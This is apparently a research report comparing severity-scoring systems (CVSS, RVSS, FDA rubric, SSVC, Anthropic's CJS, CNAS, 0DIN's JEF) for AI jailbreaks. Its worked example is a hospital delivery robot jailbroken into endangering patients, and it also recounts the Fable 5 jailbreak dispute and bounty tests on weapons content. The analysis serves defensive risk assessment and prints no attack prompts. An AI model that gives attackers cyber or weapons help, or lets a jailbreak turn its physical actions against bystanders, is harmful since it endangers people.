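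CVSS can also account for compensating measures. If the hospital fits a speed limiter that the model cannot override and judges the remaining damage to integrity and availability to be Low, its score falls from 8.8 to 6.4. In version 4.0 the hospital would add the Safety value, and the difference between the two machines' ratings would explicitly refer to injury. Used this way, CVSS answers much of the complaint about deployment. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) makes that complaint about software, where the same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can operate production systems by itself.

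The optional scores help only if someone fills them in. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who work with CVSS, in which 55 per cent used the optional scores at work, although 70 per cent wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom came through security mailing lists and forums, so hospitals' own equipment staff may well use the scores less often. Resilient Cyber expects that organizations will also have to add the context for jailbreaks themselves, and that most won't.

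A hospital is also poorly placed to judge some of the answers. Whether a 150 kg robot can predictably cause a major injury depends on its top speed, its braking distance and whether a separate circuit can cut the motors, all of which the integrator knows. Version 4.0 gives firms like the integrator one metric of their own, provider urgency, which is a colour from red to clear. FIRST says the last supplier before the customer is best placed to choose it. Provider urgency is a supplemental metric, so it doesn't affect the CVSS score.

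Because some people stop at the base score, FIRST asks anyone who publishes a version 4.0 score to label it CVSS-B if it uses only the base metrics, and CVSS-BTE if it also includes the threat and environmental metrics. A careful reader would then know that a robot's CVSS-B score leaves out injury, but not how bad the injury could be.

### When analysts disagree

Full use also assumes that two competent people would score the same flaw similarly. Wunder and colleagues tested this by having each of 196 participants use CVSS 3.1 to score four real flaws. On scope, about 60 per cent answered Unchanged and 40 per cent Changed for every flaw the researchers examined. One participant wrote that asking ten people gets you "10 coin tosses". The delivery robot's flaw scores 8.1 if scope is Unchanged and 9.6 if it is Changed.

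Participants also scored the same flaws inconsistently over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of the original flaws, mixed in with two new ones, and 68 per cent put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 per cent) changed band. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy. Consulting the official documents while scoring improved accuracy, but about 30 per cent of the participants had never read them.

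These figures probably overstate the disagreement on an average flaw. Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experienced analysts had already called troublesome, and the worst of them, scope, no longer exists in version 4.0. For robots, the figures may understate the disagreement. The researchers left attack complexity, privileges and the three damage metrics out of their analysis of agreement because the answers depend so much on context, and the delivery robot's score depends on these metrics. Participants complained of missing context 67 times when scoring damage, compared with 3 times when scoring user interaction.

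One survey item, a website that lacked a protective setting, was rather like a weak refusal. The missing setting makes certain attacks easier but does not itself let an attacker in. Participants' ratings varied more for this item than for any other, and some said it was not a vulnerability. On another item of this kind, one participant reported picking an answer arbitrarily so that the total score would be low. An analyst who doubts that CVSS should be used for a jailbreak can also pick answers to produce a low score.

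Expert bodies also score the same flaw differently. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its scores with CERT/CC's in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023). On one flaw, CVE-2019-9509, they agreed on five of the eight metrics. One disagreement was over whether the attacker needed a login, and changing that answer alone would raise the delivery robot's score from 8.1 to 9.1.

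Comparisons like that will become rarer. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the body that issued the CVE had already supplied one. It made the change because submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. As a result, a robot maker that issues CVEs for its own products can now expect its score to stand unless a user asks NIST for another.

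### Arithmetic on categories

Even if every analyst gave the same answers, the score would look more exact than it is. Low and High are ordinal categories, which have an order but no fixed distance between them, like "mild" and "severe" pain. The version 3.1 formula multiplies and adds them as if they were measurements. Spring and colleagues objected in 2018 that neither theory nor evidence justifies this kind of arithmetic.

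According to FIRST, its working group set the constants by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity bands by judgement, then adjusting the formula with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche until the scores roughly matched the bands. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a combination it considered High could score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The delivery robot's score of 6.8, which is rated Medium, falls within that range.

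Version 4.0 deals with most of this objection. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets and asked experts to compare them, so the order of the scores comes from direct judgements of which flaw is worse. Within each set, the method still uses some arithmetic that treats every step from one answer to the next as equal. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. CERT/CC's own implementation of version 4.0 goes further, replacing the numerical score with a decision table that returns a severity band. A hospital would lose nothing by this, since nobody could say how a robot scored 8.1 differs from one scored 8.2.

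### Severity and risk

FIRST's general reply to critics is that CVSS measures severity and people blame it for failing to measure risk. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and on what the owner stands to lose. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page also states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days, but it provides no estimate for a jailbreak without a CVE number.

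The reply is a good answer to the complaint that attackers ignore many flaws with high scores, but it works poorly for injury, because how badly a flaw can hurt someone is part of its severity in the ordinary sense of the word. FIRST seems to have partly conceded this by adding safety values in version 4.0, though it still lists threats to life as outside the system. The success rate is harder to classify as severity or risk. It affects how likely a given attack is to cause harm, which suggests risk, but it is also a property of the flaw that a tester can measure before anyone attacks, and both versions of CVSS already include it in a crude form.

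US federal agencies no longer have to use CVSS to decide what to patch first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. A directive issued on 10 June 2026 (CISA, 2026) tells them to prioritize patches by risk, an approach close to the decision-tree method SSVC. Agencies consider whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are already known to use the flaw, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The delivery robot would rank low on the first two criteria because it sits on an internal network and nobody has attacked it yet. The last criterion treats total control of a 150 kg robot the same as total control of a vacuum cleaner.

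## Scoring systems that count injury to people

Version 2 of CVSS had a metric for collateral damage, which included loss of life, but version 3 dropped it. Coley and Chase (2019), in *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices*, report that several members of their working group had found the metric useful. Four other methods account for bodily harm, each in a different way. In the delivery robot case, one gives a score of 10.0, another gives a score between 8.1 and 9.9, another rates the risk "uncontrolled", and the last would probably give an instruction to deal with the flaw at the next regular maintenance.

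### Adding points for injury

The most direct method is to add a number for injury to the CVSS formula. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) did this in the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), described in *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities*. Most of them worked at Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, and two worked at the security firm IOActive. They started from CVSS 3.0, whose base formula differs from version 3.1's only in a detail of rounding.

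The main addition is a safety metric. An analyst chooses Human (0.35) if the flaw could hurt people directly, Environmental (0.15) if it could damage only the surroundings, and None or Unknown (0) otherwise. The formula multiplies this value by 1.2 and adds the result to the impact sub-score.

RVSS also scores the attacker's position differently from CVSS, which gives physical access a low weight because servers usually sit behind locked doors. Anyone can walk up to a robot in an airport, so RVSS has separate weights for robots in public places, in restricted places such as hospitals, and in isolation.

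A new metric for age raises the scores of older flaws, on the reasoning that the manufacturer should already have fixed them. Its value is 1.0 in the first month after a report and 1.5 after three years.

For the delivery robot, the attack vector is Adjacent Network (0.62), since the attacker has to be on the hospital's own network. The other CVSS answers stay as they were, and the flaw is new:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 × 1.0 = 2.068

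Impact sub-score = 0.8064 + (1.2 × 0.35) = 1.2264

Impact = 6.42 × 1.2264 = 7.873

Base score = 2.068 + 7.873 = 9.941, which rounds up to 10.0

The possibility of injury raises the robot's score from 7.3 to 10.0, so RVSS does account for what CVSS leaves out. But it measures only whether a person could get hurt, so the robot vacuum cleaner that drives into people's ankles is also rated Human and scores 10.0.

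The scale also has little room at the top. Any flaw that lets an attacker do High damage to integrity and availability on a robot that could hurt someone starts at 7.9, before the analyst considers how hard the attack is. If the analyst rates the delivery robot's attack complexity as High because four in five attempts fail, the score falls only to 9.1. Cutting the success rate from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would again leave the score unchanged.

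Age is an awkward metric for jailbreaks. A manufacturer may retrain its model twice and fit a speed limiter, but if the jailbreak still works occasionally, its score would rise from 9.1 to 9.7 after three years. It is also unclear what date to count from if each new version of the model blocks the old wording and someone finds another that works.

Under RVSS, analysts score a flaw in shared software by assuming a reasonable worst case for how others will use that software. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues object that CVSS can give a flaw in a communication library a score of 0 because the library does no harm until someone builds it into a robot. If the RVSS rule were applied to a general-purpose language model, its developer would have to score a jailbreak as if the model were driving the most dangerous machine a customer might plausibly connect to it, and the developer may not know what that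 machine is.

The paper compares the two systems on four flaws:

| Flaw | CVSS 3.0 | RVSS | What moved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotis educational robots obey commands without a login | 9.1 | 7.7 | The attacker usually needs physical access |
| An attacker can inject commands into the VGo telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10.0 | Age, and possible damage to surroundings |
| A memory bug gives full control of Universal Robots arms | 10.0 | 10.0 | Nothing, as both scores are at the maximum |
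| A bug in the ROS 2 communication software | 0 | 5.9 | Possible injury, assuming the bug lets an attacker take control |

The first row best supports RVSS, which scores a flaw in what are mostly toys below one in an industrial arm. The RVSS score in the second row is harder to defend. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues write that the VGo, which has a restricted speed, presents little danger to people or surroundings, yet RVSS gives its flaw the same 10.0 as the arm's. They had no independent ranking of the four flaws to check either scoring system against, so the comparison shows that the scores differ but not which are better.

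RVSS doesn't seem to be widely used. No adoption figures are available, but its own contributors still use CVSS. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes 38 vulnerabilities that a joint project with Alias Robotics found in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The article mentions the firm's work on RVSS, but gives the lawnmower's open debugging service a CVSS score of 10.0 and no RVSS score. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from strangers up to 70 metres away, which is the kind of flaw RVSS was meant for. One article is weak evidence about an industry, but few firms had more reason to use RVSS than these two.

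### Questions for medical devices

MITRE took a more cautious approach under contract to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Coley and Chase kept the CVSS 3.0 formula and wrote a rubric of questions that lead the analyst to each value. They recommend that a group answer the questions together, including someone who knows the device's engineering and someone who knows how hospitals use it. In October 2020 the FDA qualified the rubric for assessing flaws in devices already on the market, and MITRE lists calculators that others have built for it.

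For the delivery robot, the first few questions lead to the same values as plain CVSS: Network for the attack vector, Low for the privileges required and None for user interaction.

Attack complexity depends on whether the attacker can exploit the flaw at will. Under the explanatory notes, a jailbreak that works in 20 of 100 trials could be rated either way. Complexity is Low if the attacker can make "repeated attempts to exploit the vulnerability, with minimal effort", and High if the attack takes repeated steps with "a low or unpredictable chance of success". The rubric has an advantage over plain CVSS here because it has a general rule that the analyst picks the worst case when several answers are valid, which makes the value Low.

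The rubric also assumes the more severe answer when the analyst doesn't know. If the hospital's analyst can't tell whether the model and the wheels belong to the same security authority, scope is set to Changed and the score rises from 8.1 to 9.6. If the analyst also doesn't know whether the jailbreak exposes patient data, confidentiality becomes High and the score reaches 9.9. This default is sensible for an infusion pump whose manufacturer can look up the answers within a day. For a jailbreak, the answers may stay unknown for months, and during that time the score mainly reflects the analyst's lack of information.

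The questions about damage are the heart of the rubric. The analyst considers six kinds of data or function:

- patient records
- diagnosis and monitoring
- delivery of therapy
- clinical workflow
- system data such as passwords
- anything else that is critical

The analyst decides how badly an attacker could expose, alter or block each one. The worst rating for exposure becomes the confidentiality value, the worst for alteration becomes the integrity value, and the worst for blocking becomes the availability value.

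A hijacked delivery robot can seriously delay medicines, so integrity and availability are rated High under delivery of therapy. These ratings match the earlier CVSS vector, but they reflect the delay to medicines rather than the risk of the robot knocking down a patient. Collisions are considered only if the analyst thinks of them under "anything else". Coley and Chase acknowledge that the rubric also does not single out safety functions such as emergency-stop signals, and they presume that damage to these would also affect therapy or monitoring. That presumption is reasonable for a machine attached to a patient, but much weaker for a robot that drives past patients.

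The rubric flags most questions about altering or blocking something with the note "PIPS", for potential impact to patient safety, meaning that the flaw may need a separate hazard analysis. Analysts therefore assess the injury itself outside the score.

The rubric has another gap when a visitor jailbreaks the robot by talking to it. Because the visitor uses no network and touches nothing, the rubric's questions lead to the value Local, which it describes as having a login or command-line access to the device. For a robot that takes spoken orders from anyone, replacing Network with Local lowers the score from 9.1 to 7.7, although the visitor needs less access than a staff member who types the command.

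The evidence for the rubric comes from two pilots with four device manufacturers, which the FDA describes in its *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*. Manufacturers rescored six flaws they had already scored with CVSS. Three stayed in the same severity band, and two dropped a band because the questions made people reconsider scope. One rose from 5.3 to 8.0 after the team noticed effects on data that the original report had not mentioned.

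To test consistency, two teams at the same manufacturer independently scored three flaws, and they agreed on the band each time. By comparison, the summary reports that the US National Vulnerability Database and ICS-CERT, a US government team for industrial systems, chose identical vectors for past medical device flaws only about 37 per cent of the time. But three flaws is a very small sample, and colleagues who work on the same product are more likely to agree than two separate agencies. For one of the three flaws, the summary lists identical answers from both teams but scores of 7.5 and 8.3, which is exactly the gap that a different answer on scope would produce.

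The participants liked the rubric and felt its scores were more accurate. Their products included infusion pumps, implants and dialysis machines, none of which can move around on their own.

### Acceptable or unacceptable risk

Under guidance the FDA issued in December 2016, a manufacturer separately rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, then uses a matrix of the two ratings to classify the risk. The risk is "controlled" if what remains of it after all protective measures is acceptable, and "uncontrolled" if it is not. The FDA recommends choosing one of the two even when the case is unclear.

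The FDA guidance suggests five levels of harm, from inconvenience to death. These levels distinguish between the two machines that CVSS treats alike. A vacuum cleaner that hits an ankle causes Negligible or Minor harm. A 150 kg robot that breaks a patient's hip causes at least Serious harm, meaning an injury that needs professional treatment, and Critical harm if the patient never walks properly again. The FDA's example makes the same distinction between a thermometer that gives false readings and an insulin pump that gives wrong doses.

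The FDA acknowledges that the probability of an attack is often very difficult to estimate. It accepts the traditional approach in device safety, which is to use a reasonable worst case or assume that the attack will happen, but it prefers that manufacturers use a scoring tool such as CVSS.

Both options work poorly for a jailbreak. Assuming that the attack will happen ignores its success rate, so a drop from 20 per cent to 1 per cent doesn't change the result in the matrix. Using CVSS brings damage into the exploitability rating again, because the FDA lists the damage metrics among the factors for exploitability. Damage accounts for 5.2 points of the delivery robot's total of 8.1, but it has little to do with how easy the attack is. The guidance leaves the weighting to the manufacturer, so a careful one could use only the exploitability part, which is 2.8 out of a possible 3.9, or 1.6 if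 attack complexity is High.

The choice hardly matters for the delivery robot as first described. Any member of staff can attempt the attack, ten attempts will probably be enough, and the result may be a broken hip. A matrix that classed this risk as controlled would be hard to defend.

The verdict is less obvious once the hospital adds protection. Suppose the robot normally travels at 1.5 metres per second and the integrator fits a limiter, which the model cannot override, that holds it to 0.5. Its kinetic energy (½*mv*²) falls from about 169 joules to 19. A healthy nurse might now only be bruised, but an 85-year-old with a walking frame could still fall and break a hip. The same robot with the same limiter could therefore be a controlled risk in a laundry corridor and an uncontrolled one on a geriatric ward. A manufacturer that issues one verdict for all its customers has to assume that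 the robot will be used on a geriatric ward.

The method is also limited to medical devices, and a cart that carries meals may not be one. It counts only harm to patients, so under a literal reading it would not count a collision with a nurse.

### A decision instead of a score

SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces an action. CERT/CC developed it as an alternative to CVSS, with different decision trees for those who make software and those who use it. An organization that uses the software, such as the hospital, answers four questions:

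1. Has anyone exploited the flaw, or published a way to do so?
2. How exposed is the system to attackers?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. How badly would it affect people and the organization's mission?

The answers lead to one of four instructions: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

Injury enters through the fourth question. SSVC has four safety levels, based on the safety standard IEC 61508, and an analyst combines the level with the effect on the organization's work. The levels keep apart several outcomes that CVSS 4.0 merges into one Safety value. They also reuse some of the FDA's words with different meanings, which could cause real confusion when a hospital and a manufacturer discuss the same flaw:

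| Worst outcome | FDA guidance | SSVC |
|---|---|---|
| A bruise that heals by itself | Minor | Negligible |
| A broken hip | Serious, or Critical if the damage is permanent | Marginal |
| One death | Catastrophic | Critical |
| Several deaths | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The delivery robot is rated Marginal if the worst predictable outcome is a broken hip, and Critical if the hospital thinks a frail patient could die. The robot is on an internal network, and there are no known attacks on robots like it. With those answers, the tree would probably lead to "scheduled", meaning the hospital deals with the flaw at its next regular maintenance. One confirmed attack would make the flaw more urgent.

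SSVC has a clear advantage here because its first question is about what has already happened, so the analyst doesn't have to make a forecast. But attacks on ordinary software often leave traces that defenders know how to look for, while a jailbreak may leave one odd sentence in a robot's log. A hospital that has never searched its logs will report that no attack has occurred. An answer of "none known" is therefore weaker evidence that none has occurred when the flaw is a jailbreak than when it is a missing login.

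The hospital also has to answer the question about automation. A script can send the same sentence repeatedly to every robot in the building, so an attack that looks manual when aimed at one robot can be automated. Robots can also be poorly isolated from one another. In the lawnmower case, IOActive reports that the testers started from one compromised machine, found 267 others connected to the manufacturer's server and confirmed that they could command any of them. The hospital should answer yes if its delivery robots share a server in this way.

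Much of the US government must now follow a version of this approach. A 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, gave federal agencies 15 days to fix flaws in internet-facing systems rated critical under CVSS and 30 days to fix those rated high. In June 2026, CISA combined that directive and a later one on known exploited flaws into BOD 26-04. How quickly agencies must fix a flaw now depends on the four criteria described earlier: public exposure, known exploitation, automation and technical impact.

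These closely resemble questions in SSVC, but SSVC's question about injury is missing. With the full SSVC method, the hospital would at least have to consider whether a patient could die.

FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, describes the criterion on known exploitation as whether a flaw is listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw needs a CVE number to enter that catalogue, so a jailbreak without one could injure people repeatedly and still not count as known to be exploited.

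The directive covers civilian agencies in the executive branch, so it would apply to a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to a private one. It does not bind federal contractors directly, though agencies must review their contracts with those who run systems for them, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, urging "all partners" to adopt similar practices. FedRAMP requires matching rules by 7 December 2026, and these could apply to a company that provides a robot's model to agencies from the cloud.

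### What safety engineers rate

Engineers in functional safety, the discipline that deals with failures of machine parts, were rating injuries long before anyone jailbroke a robot. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses three ratings. Severity is how badly someone could be hurt, exposure is how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability is how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Standards for factory machines use similar ideas.

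The last two ratings are what the security methods mostly lack. None of the four has a separate input for how often someone stands near the machine or whether that person could get out of the way. (Exposure in SSVC refers to attackers reaching the system, and has nothing to do with bystanders.)

Applying the car standard to the delivery robot shows how the method works. Suppose a collision could cause severe injuries that the victim would probably survive, which is S2 on a scale that ends at S3. Someone is within the robot's reach for 5 per cent of its operating time, which is E3 out of 4. Most people can step aside, so controllability is C2 out of 3. The standard's table assigns this combination level A, the lowest of four levels from A to D. The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must engineer the protective function, such as the brakes, but not how quickly anyone should repair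 a flaw.

These ratings assume that nobody chooses when the failure happens. A worn sensor is as likely to fail in an empty corridor as in a crowded one, but an attacker can wait until a patient with a walking frame comes out of a lift. The 5 per cent figure then no longer limits the danger, so exposure becomes E4, and the patient cannot step aside, so controllability becomes C3. The level rises from A to C even though the robot has not changed.

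An attacker who chooses when and where to act can make a collision much more likely. As a rough example, suppose the jailbreak works in 20 per cent of attempts, a person is present 5 per cent of the time, and the emergency stop acts too late to prevent one collision in ten. If the attempts came at random moments, the chance of a collision per attempt would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If the attacker waits for a person to appear, the chance rises to 2 per cent. If the attacker also picks a place where the stop can never act in time, it rises to 20 per cent, 200 times the figure for random moments.

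Whether a stop acts in time is at least something an engineer can work out. The stopping distance is the distance the robot covers before the brakes respond plus the distance it needs to brake:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A robot that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only about 0.4 metres from 0.5 metres per second. If its sensors first detect a person one metre away, around a blind corner, it can stop in time only at the lower speed. The wording of a prompt can't change this result if the speed limiter and brakes are separate from the model.

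That condition matters because safety engineers often rely on redundancy. Two independent protections that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together about once in a million. But if both are language models, one that watches for people and one that checks the plan, a single sentence may defeat both, and multiplying their failure rates would then give a figure that is far too low. Functional safety does address faults that have a common cause, including design errors, but its failure rates describe equipment and don't account for someone searching for an input that defeats every protection.

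In guidance from 2026, the FDA tells manufacturers to manage security risk and safety risk in separate processes, because the possible harms and the factors to assess may differ. It also wants each process checked against the other, so that a measure against one kind of risk does not create the other. This could easily happen with the delivery robot. A hospital might configure it to stop whenever a filter detects a suspicious instruction, which would reduce the danger of collisions. But anyone who knew a phrase that triggers the filter could then block a fire door by making the 150 kg robot stop in front of it.

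## Scoring systems made for AI jailbreaks

Scales designed specifically for jailbreaks are newer than CVSS, SSVC and the FDA's matrix, which were made for software bugs and device faults. In June 2026, a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government over a single jailbreak gave developers a pressing reason to want such a scale.

### The Fable 5 dispute

That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, and that it had apparently given them information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the model. It was the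 first time the US government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic then cut off public access entirely.

Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both statements could be true, because Anthropic was describing how many requests the jailbreak works on and the administration was describing who reported it. Neither statement covers how much damage someone could do with it. A severity scale would have given both sides the same questions to answer, though it would not have produced the missing evidence.

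The controls ended on 30 June. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and that it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon's researchers had reportedly helped to start the dispute.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published the draft within days as Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An analyst assigns a band by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

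Capability gain, which Anthropic also calls uplift, measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public attack kits. The top score of 4 is for output that matches a domain expert's work, or speeds experts up significantly, and would have severe consequences if misused. The score drops if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

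Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how little work and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic distinguishes this skill, which is in using language models, from the hacking skill that capability gain concerns. A jailbreak that only an experienced prompter can operate may still give a professional hacker new capabilities.

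The last axis, discoverability, is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique gets the top score if it is already public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, or both. These criteria can conflict, since a jailbreak that a trusted researcher found in an afternoon and kept confidential seems to qualify for both the top score and 0.

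The analyst adds the four scores to get the band, with two special rules. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever the other axes would have shown. Otherwise the calculated band is a floor, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- a single output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software
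- nobody can mitigate the jailbreak soon
- the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other open findings

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields a harmless example of SQL injection, an old technique for attacking databases, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

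Adding up categories in this way invites the same objection that Spring and colleagues made to the CVSS formula. But Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests a defence. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability) = log(gain × breadth × ease × availability)

On this reading, the total represents a product. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they lacked, the product is zero however many tasks it works on. In a plain sum, a useless jailbreak would still score points for being broad and public, so the scale needs the stopping rule. Anthropic doesn't state this reasoning or offer evidence that one step on each axis multiplies the danger by the same amount. Still, the rule makes sense for the kind of harm the scale was built for.

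### A baseline that moves

The stopping rule makes a jailbreak's rating depend on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, a flaw in widely used logging software. In two hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model that month and it finds the flaw, on the assumption that no other tool or model could. Both jailbreaks are rated severe. In a third example, a jailbroken model does essentially the same thing today, but the rating falls to CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

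This makes sense for security research because defenders search for vulnerabilities too. Anthropic argues that they gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. Stopping a model from finding a flaw that any scanner can find would inconvenience defenders and hardly slow attackers. Anthropic uses a similar test to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. It aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to treat other searches as low-risk.

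But a moving baseline can hide a gradual increase in danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, calls this "risk creep" in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each slightly better at hacking than the last. A jailbreak of any of them looks minor if the analyst compares the model with its predecessor, but a jailbreak of the tenth might look alarming if the analyst compares it with the first. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the Forum points out that it could hold back a careful company while its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The report does not settle which baseline to use.

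The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every Forum member has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for these threats are hard to set.

In November the Forum proposed its own scale for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a "CVSS-style" rating based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These correspond closely to the first three axes of CJS, so uplift is still part of the rating. Ferreira's list doesn't include discoverability, but it is too short to conclude that the Forum dropped it. Dropping it would matter for disclosure, because publishing a jailbreak makes it more severe under CJS, while CVSS base scores don't change on publication.

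The proposal also has a different sponsor. A government comparing jailbreaks of two companies' models needs both companies to use the same scale, and competitors may more readily adopt a scale from a body they belong to than from Anthropic.

### What other scales measure

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published its own four axes for assessing jailbreaks, to help the US government decide how to respond to them. CNAS doesn't combine the axes into a single score.

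Universality ranges from a jailbreak that works for a single prompt to one that works across several fields. Depth describes whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Unlocks covers how dangerous the results are, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

CJS has no direct counterpart to depth, but the Fable 5 case shows why depth is worth recording. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, says the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model and days to extend it to longer tasks the model performs as an agent. A rating made on the first day would have missed the extended version, which is more serious.

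0DIN, which pays researchers for reports of jailbreaks, has a scale that anyone can calculate. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, for retargetability, is the share of test subjects on which it works, or 0 if it works on only one kind of content. FD, for fidelity, is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 by affecting 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, working on 2 of 3 subjects and producing output of 80 per cent quality.

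0DIN uses five standard tests. Four concern illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and for these, software checks how much of the necessary technical content the model's answer contains. The fifth measures how much of the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book the model reproduces word for word. To qualify for a bounty, a jailbreak must reach 80 per cent on the Harry Potter test or 70 per cent on one of the others. 0DIN gives no credit for dangerous ingredients that a model mentions while refusing to help, or for lists of generic laboratory supplies. These exclusions address some of the false successes that Nguyen and colleagues found with keyword matching.

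JEF's formula is public, and two people with the same test results will get the same score, which CVSS does not guarantee. But no term in the formula measures how dangerous a jailbreak's output is, although 0DIN says that JEF ranks jailbreaks partly on that basis. If two jailbreaks affect the same models, one that produces only a perfect copy of the Harry Potter chapter scores the same as one that produces only perfect instructions for a nerve agent.

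OWASP, a non-profit best known for its guides to software security, adapts the concepts of traditional vulnerability scoring to AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS). The project argues that CVSS alone is not enough because it doesn't adequately capture inputs crafted to manipulate a model, and because an AI system's reasoning is hard to observe or predict. AIVSS has detailed rubrics and considers environmental factors. It could suit robots better than a scale based on uplift, provided that analysts count a robot's weight, its speed and the people near it as part of its environment.

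The three scales written for jailbreaks have much in common:

| What an analyst considers | CJS | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Capability gain | Part of unlocks | Not included |
| Range of forbidden tasks | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
| Number of models affected | Not included | Not an axis | Vendor and model shares |
| Effort to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Not included | Not included |
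| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not included |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Injury to a bystander | Not included | Possibly part of unlocks | Not included |

### Scoring the delivery robot

Anthropic wrote CJS for cyberattacks, so applying it to a robot is an interpretation and not a rating that Anthropic has endorsed.

The analyst scores capability gain first. In the delivery robot case, the staff member who sends the jailbreak learns nothing about hacking and gets no attack code or list of vulnerabilities. If the analyst reads the criterion literally, the capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, like the SQL injection example from a tutorial. The rating would be the same even if the robot drove at a person in every trial.

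Reviewers might try to raise a robot jailbreak's rating. Anthropic's reasons for raising a rating include the lack of any near-term mitigation, which applies to many robot jailbreaks. It is unclear whether reviewers may raise a rating after the stopping rule has ended the scoring. If they may, they would have to judge the injury themselves, because none of the four axes measures injury.

The mismatch arises because chatbots and robots cause harm in different ways. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, the harm usually depends on what they do with the answer, so how much the answer adds to their abilities is a fair guide to how much harm will follow. A robot's model controls the wheels, so a jailbreak can injure a patient even if the attacker learns nothing. Capability gain is therefore no longer a factor in the product above.

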